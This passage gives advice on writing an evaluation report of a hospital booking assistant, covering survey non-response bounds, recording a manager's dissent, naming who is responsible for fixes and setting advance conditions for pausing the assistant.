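Suppose 72 of the 240 desk patients who answered, or 30%, said the wait had harmed their health. Depending on how the 160 who didn't answer would have responded, the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Readers should see the response rate and that range in the main text, along with whatever the evaluator learned by phoning some of the people who hadn't replied.

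The evaluator should include any dissent next to the finding, in the dissenter's own words, with any evidence that bears on it. Here the evaluator might add that waits also rose from 12 to 14 days in similar clinics without the assistant. The manager would then be partly right, since the shortage could explain about two of the seven extra days. Omitting the objection would have made the findings look more certain and given the manager a good reason to ignore the report.

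Naming a person could bring back the fear of blame that Zimring and Rosenheck describe. The report should therefore name the person responsible for the repair, whether or not they caused the fault, and that person must have the money and authority to carry it out. The head of bookings can reserve appointments but can't retrain a model. If the assistant misunderstands patients who write in Welsh, the hospital needs one person to pass their messages to a receptionist straight away and a named contact at the supplier to correct the fault.

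The head of bookings shouldn't carry out the check in June, and the evaluator should measure waits the same way as before. The report should also say in advance what happens if desk patients are still waiting more than 14 days. For example, the hospital could stop the assistant from offering early appointments until the wait comes down.
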